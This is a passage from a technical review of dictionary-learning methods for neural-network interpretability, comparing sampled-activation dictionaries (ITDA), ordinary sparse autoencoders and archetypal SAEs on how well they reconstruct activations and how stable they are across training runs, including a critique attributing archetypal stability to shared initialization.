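
The order of the texts also affects the dictionary. Suppose three activations of length 1 point at 0, 15 and 30 degrees, each reconstruction can use one atom, and the threshold is again 0.1. An atom 15 degrees away leaves a squared error of 0.07, and one 30 degrees away leaves 0.25. Starting from an empty dictionary, the order 0, 15, 30 produces two atoms, at 0 and 30 degrees. If the activation at 15 degrees comes first, it is the only atom, because it reconstructs the other two well enough. The same data can give dictionaries of different sizes with no atoms in common.

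Leask and colleagues think the order of the data could be very important for language models, but leave it to future work. Order may matter especially because neighbouring tokens in a text often have similar activations. When the program processes many activations at once, it can add several similar ones to the dictionary before any of them can be used to rebuild the others. Leask and colleagues remove repeated atoms afterwards, but near-copies may remain. In their decomposition of a token from a text about a camera system, at least four of the 23 listed atoms come from one patent about electrical insulation.

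As with column selection, a researcher could test stability by repeating the procedure, in this case with the same texts in different orders. At eight minutes per dictionary, this would be practical for a model as small as GPT-2. Comparing two models, however, requires the same texts in the same order, because otherwise the effects of order would be mixed with the differences between the models.

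### Sampled activations from an image generator

*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko et al., 2025) applied ITDA to FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter model that generates images from text. It used gradient pursuit, a variant of matching pursuit that also adjusts the coefficients of atoms it has already chosen. At similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed the activations better than SAEs, the reverse of the result on Gemma 2 2B.

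This may be partly because the model's activations are difficult for SAEs. Most of the variance lies along a few dozen directions, and when Shabalin and colleagues trained SAEs on the raw activations, over 99% of the features were almost never active. Rotating the activations onto their principal components and scaling each component to the same variance reduced this share to below 30%. They also normalised the activations for ITDA but didn't rotate them, so the two methods received different inputs.

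They also tried to improve ITDA's selection rule by limiting how many atoms it could add early on, grouping similar atoms afterwards, and storing only the part of an activation that the dictionary couldn't rebuild. None of these changes gave a significantly better balance between dictionary size and accuracy. The last would also have given up the method's main attraction, which is that each atom is an activation some input produced. In the earlier example, it would store the direction (0, 1), which is what remains of (1, 2) after two steps, and no input produced that activation.

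Shabalin and colleagues scored interpretability automatically, as in the language-model studies, but had a vision-language model describe the images that most activated each unit. ITDA atoms and SAE features scored about equally well. MLP neurons generally scored lower, though a few scored exceptionally high.

When Shabalin and colleagues looked at examples themselves, they noticed that SAE features often stood for objects such as hats and faces, while ITDA atoms usually stood for colours, textures or regions of the image. The scores had missed this difference. They caution that their scoring method may pick up on simple properties such as colour, which could favour ITDA. They changed generated images by adding SAE features to the activations but report no such experiment with ITDA atoms, so the comparison doesn't show whether sampled activations would work as well for controlling the model.

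## Does tying a learned dictionary to the data make it more reliable?

Building every atom from recorded activations keeps a dictionary close to the data, and in vision models it may help the dictionary distinguish objects. But there is no good evidence yet that it makes independent training runs produce the same atoms, which was the main reason for proposing it. The runs that seemed to produce matching atoms had started from identical dictionaries.

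The method is a compromise between the sampled activations of the previous section, which are real but mix several features, and the atoms of an ordinary SAE, which can point in any direction.

### How much do dictionaries differ between runs?

SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed when training an SAE with 131,000 atoms on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features appeared in both runs, so labels made for one dictionary may not fit another.

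In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in vision models. They paired each atom in one dictionary with an atom in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, and reported that average. Ordinary TopK SAEs scored only 0.54 on DINOv2, an image model. Fel and colleagues interpret a score of about 0.5 as half the concepts surviving and the other half being new, but the average would also be 0.5 if every atom had turned by 60 degrees.

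How much learned dictionaries disagree varies a lot. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that five SAEs with only 15 atoms each matched on 93.3% of their atoms. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with TopK SAEs on language-model activations. They also cite a theorem under which two exact sparse dictionaries must agree, but it requires an impractical amount of data. A dictionary with 16 atoms, three active at a time, needs about 941,000 activations, and the number grows very rapidly for larger dictionaries.

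In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 atoms each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted an atom as reappearing if another run had an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of atoms reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10%, the unstable ones, reappeared in almost none. Longer training helped only up to a point, and 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The unstable atoms mattered less for reconstruction and prediction, and more often stood for letter patterns such as words starting with "Tro".

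Still, the unstable atoms of different runs spanned similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 shared a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but atoms for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane was a real feature of the data, but the choice of atoms within it was partly arbitrary, much like the choice of singular vectors when their singular values are equal.

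### Atoms as averages

Archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994, describes every data point as a weighted average of a few archetypes. Each archetype is itself a weighted average of data points. An archetypal SAE, the method that Fel and colleagues propose, keeps the second requirement and builds its dictionary as

D = WA

where each row of W contains weights that are never negative and add up to one. The atoms then lie in the convex hull of the data, which is the set of all such averages. If a row of W has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the atom is a sampled activation.

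In the table at the start of this report, "the cat slept" has the activation (2, 1, 0) and "a dog barked" has (1, 2, 0). Weighting them equally gives the atom (1.5, 1.5, 0). No weights give (1, 0, 0), which is neuron 1 alone, because every text that activates neuron 1 also activates neuron 2. No weights give the contrast (1, −1, 0) either.

W needs one column per activation, and the DINOv2 experiments used about 250 million image patches. Fel and colleagues therefore work with a summary of the data:

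1. Group the activations into 32,000 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method, and put the clusters' averages (centroids) in a matrix C.
2. Set D = WC and start W as the identity matrix, so that the first atom is the first centroid, the second atom the second centroid, and so on.
3. Train W together with the encoder and leave C fixed. At every step, replace negative weights with zero and divide each row by its sum.

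Averaging pulls the hull inward. If the data are the numbers 0, 1, 9 and 10, the centroids of the two obvious clusters are 0.5 and 9.5, and no average of those can reach 0 or 10. The relaxed version makes up for this by adding a correction,

D = WC + Λ

in which no row of Λ may be longer than a chosen limit δ. Whether this is a small correction depends on the size of the activations. With δ = 1, the cat activation can become (2, 0, 0), so the atom can represent neuron 1 alone after all. In a layer with 768 standardised coordinates, a typical activation has a length of about 28, and the same δ can turn it only slightly.

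### What a blend loses

In the DINOv2 experiments, a centroid is the average of about 7,800 patches, and an atom can combine many centroids. An atom therefore doesn't come from a single input, as a sampled activation does. A researcher can look up the patches with the most weight in an atom, but the atom may not closely resemble any of them. For example, an equal blend of four perpendicular activations of the same length has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with each.

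Averaging doesn't necessarily separate features either. If apples always appear with other fruit in the data, every average that includes apples includes other fruit as well. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out what this could do to a family of related concepts. Suppose k of the K fruits in a family are active, and each differs from the shared "fruit" direction by a perpendicular component of length α. An SAE that pays a penalty λ for every active atom can use k exact atoms at a cost of λk, or one general atom at a cost of λ + α²k, where the second term is the squared error. The general atom is cheaper once λ exceeds

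α²k / (k − 1)

For an archetypal SAE, Zhang and colleagues multiply this threshold by 1 − k/K. With α = 1 and two of four fruits active, the threshold falls from 2 to 1, so the SAE stops representing the fruits separately sooner. They present this as a heuristic, and it assumes that no average of inputs can isolate one fruit. In their model, an input with only one fruit would isolate it, so the argument applies only when such inputs are missing or the centroids have blended them with others.

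### The results on vision models

These are some of the results of Fel and colleagues on DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms per dictionary:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Distance from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| TopK SAE | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Convex NMF | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.06 |

The last column is one minus the cosine similarity between each atom and its nearest recorded activation, averaged over atoms. Convex NMF is an older method that also builds its atoms from the data. The relaxed archetypal SAE appeared to combine the stability of convex NMF with the accuracy of a TopK SAE.

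Fel and colleagues also tested plausibility, meaning how closely the atoms match the directions an image classifier uses to recognise its classes. With 32,000 atoms, the average best cosine similarity on a ViT classifier was 0.29 for the TopK SAE and 0.50 for the relaxed archetypal SAE with δ = 1. On ConvNeXt, another classifier, the scores were 0.17 and 0.56, although with only 512 atoms the TopK SAE did better. A centroid of patches from one class may already point roughly towards that class, so it would help to know how the untrained centroids score.

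The identifiability test used collages of four objects, drawn from sets of about 9 to 20, and each SAE had as many atoms as there were objects in the set. The score was how accurately the best single unit detected whether an object was present. On DINOv2, the average was 81% for TopK SAEs and 94% for relaxed archetypal ones. The TopK result is weak and the archetypal result is strong, since with 20 objects a unit that never activates would be right about 80% of the time.

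### Runs that began with the same dictionary

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Ablating Archetypes* that the stability result comes from initialization. W starts as the identity matrix and the centroids are the same in every run, so all the archetypal runs begin with the same atoms and differ only in their initial encoders. Ordinary SAEs begin with unrelated random atoms, so they score high only if they learn the same dictionary during training.

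To test this, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs on layer 6 of Pythia-160M for 50 million tokens. They measured the distance between each atom and its nearest match in the other run as one minus their cosine similarity. For archetypal runs with the shared start, the distance stayed at about zero throughout. When they chose W and Λ at random for each run, it fell from 0.88 to about 0.35. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts ended at about 0.17, so the archetypal constraint seems to have slowed convergence between runs.

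They also gave an ordinary TopK SAE the centroids as its starting atoms. This table shows the distance between two runs after one-to-one matching, with the share of variance explained in brackets:

| Version | DINOv2, rabbit images | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random start | 0.433 (0.573) | 0.200 (0.937) |
| Archetypal SAE, centroid start | 0.243 (0.542) | 0.170 (0.758) |
| Ordinary SAE, centroid start | 0.068 (0.570) | 0.112 (0.914) |

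The ordinary SAE initialized from the centroids gave the most consistent results across runs. The archetypal SAE gave identical numbers with its constraint switched off, but this doesn't independently confirm the result, because the two models are mathematically the same without the constraint.

The comparison with random starts is less conclusive than it looks. If the random weights in W are spread over many centroids, every archetypal atom begins near the average of the data, which may be a poor place to start. A fairer test might compute each run's centroids from a different sample of the data. Brzozowski and Chung also tried only one setting of each method, and acknowledge that longer training could change the ranking. Their rabbit experiment is much smaller than the original DINOv2 experiment, and even the ordinary SAE explained only 57% of the variance.

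The theory doesn't rescue the stability claim. Fel and colleagues prove that if two data matrices differ by at most ε, their archetypal dictionaries with k atoms differ by at most

√k ε + 2√k ‖A‖

where ‖A‖ is the size of the smaller data matrix. The second term remains even when the data are identical. For two atoms and the table of four texts, it allows a difference of 9.8, but no two such dictionaries in that hull can differ by more than 3.5. The bound therefore holds however badly two runs disagree.

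### Activations that lie far from zero

Cosine similarity can also exaggerate agreement, because it measures the angle between two vectors from the origin. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Centring them, which means subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

Brzozowski and Chung found that the centroids for Pythia-160M had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after it. For DINOv2, the average fell from 0.298 to about zero. Archetypal atoms are averages of such centroids, so they share the offset that centring removes, while an ordinary SAE's atoms need not.

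The offset raises the cosine less for atoms that already match. If it makes up 36% of each atom's squared length, a cosine of 0 rises to 0.36, but a cosine of 0.5 rises only to 0.68. The offset would therefore be unlikely to explain a stability of 0.93 without the shared start. It could also make atoms look closer to the data than they are, which matters for the last column of the DINOv2 table.

Fel and colleagues say that they standardised every coordinate, which includes centring. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or software library, though the published figures may still have been computed with it. Brzozowski and Chung used centred activations in their own stability experiments, so their main objection doesn't depend on whether Fel and colleagues centred theirs.

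### What remains of the case for archetypes

Brzozowski and Chung do not dispute the method's other possible benefits. They accept that atoms built from representative data have a clear geometric interpretation, and that the hull keeps the atoms from growing without limit. The plausibility and identifiability results still hold, since neither test compares runs. But the centroid start could also explain some of those gains, and Brzozowski and Chung tested the ordinary SAE with that start only on stability and reconstruction. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

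The case is weaker for language models. In the Pythia experiment, the constraint lowered the variance explained from 0.914 to 0.758. Gerasimov and colleagues also failed to get competitive reconstructions from archetypal SAEs on text, and left those SAEs out of their comparison.

### Agreement by design and agreement through training

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where runs with different starting points move towards the same solution. A program that always returned the first 100 activations as its dictionary would be perfectly stable, but we would learn nothing from it about which features the network uses. A deterministic rule for selecting columns has the same problem, so agreement between its runs means little until the rule is tested on new samples.

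Agreement between runs can be useful even when the method builds it in. An ordinary SAE started from centroids lost little accuracy, and its atoms changed much less between runs, so researchers could probably reuse many of their labels. But the agreement wouldn't be evidence that the labels are right.

Agreement between independent runs is better evidence, though it can also come from a bias the runs share. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable atoms disappeared. Automated interpretability scores don't always show this difference between trained and random networks.

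They also built a dictionary from several independently trained SAEs. They pooled the atoms, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and trained the result briefly. The new SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable atoms. Its scores rose from 0.66 to 0.67 on probing and from 0.82 to 0.85 on automated interpretability, but fell slightly on two feature-ablation tests. The method requires several training runs instead of one. Some atoms also became less stable during the final training, which suggests that the unstable directions help to reconstruct the activations.
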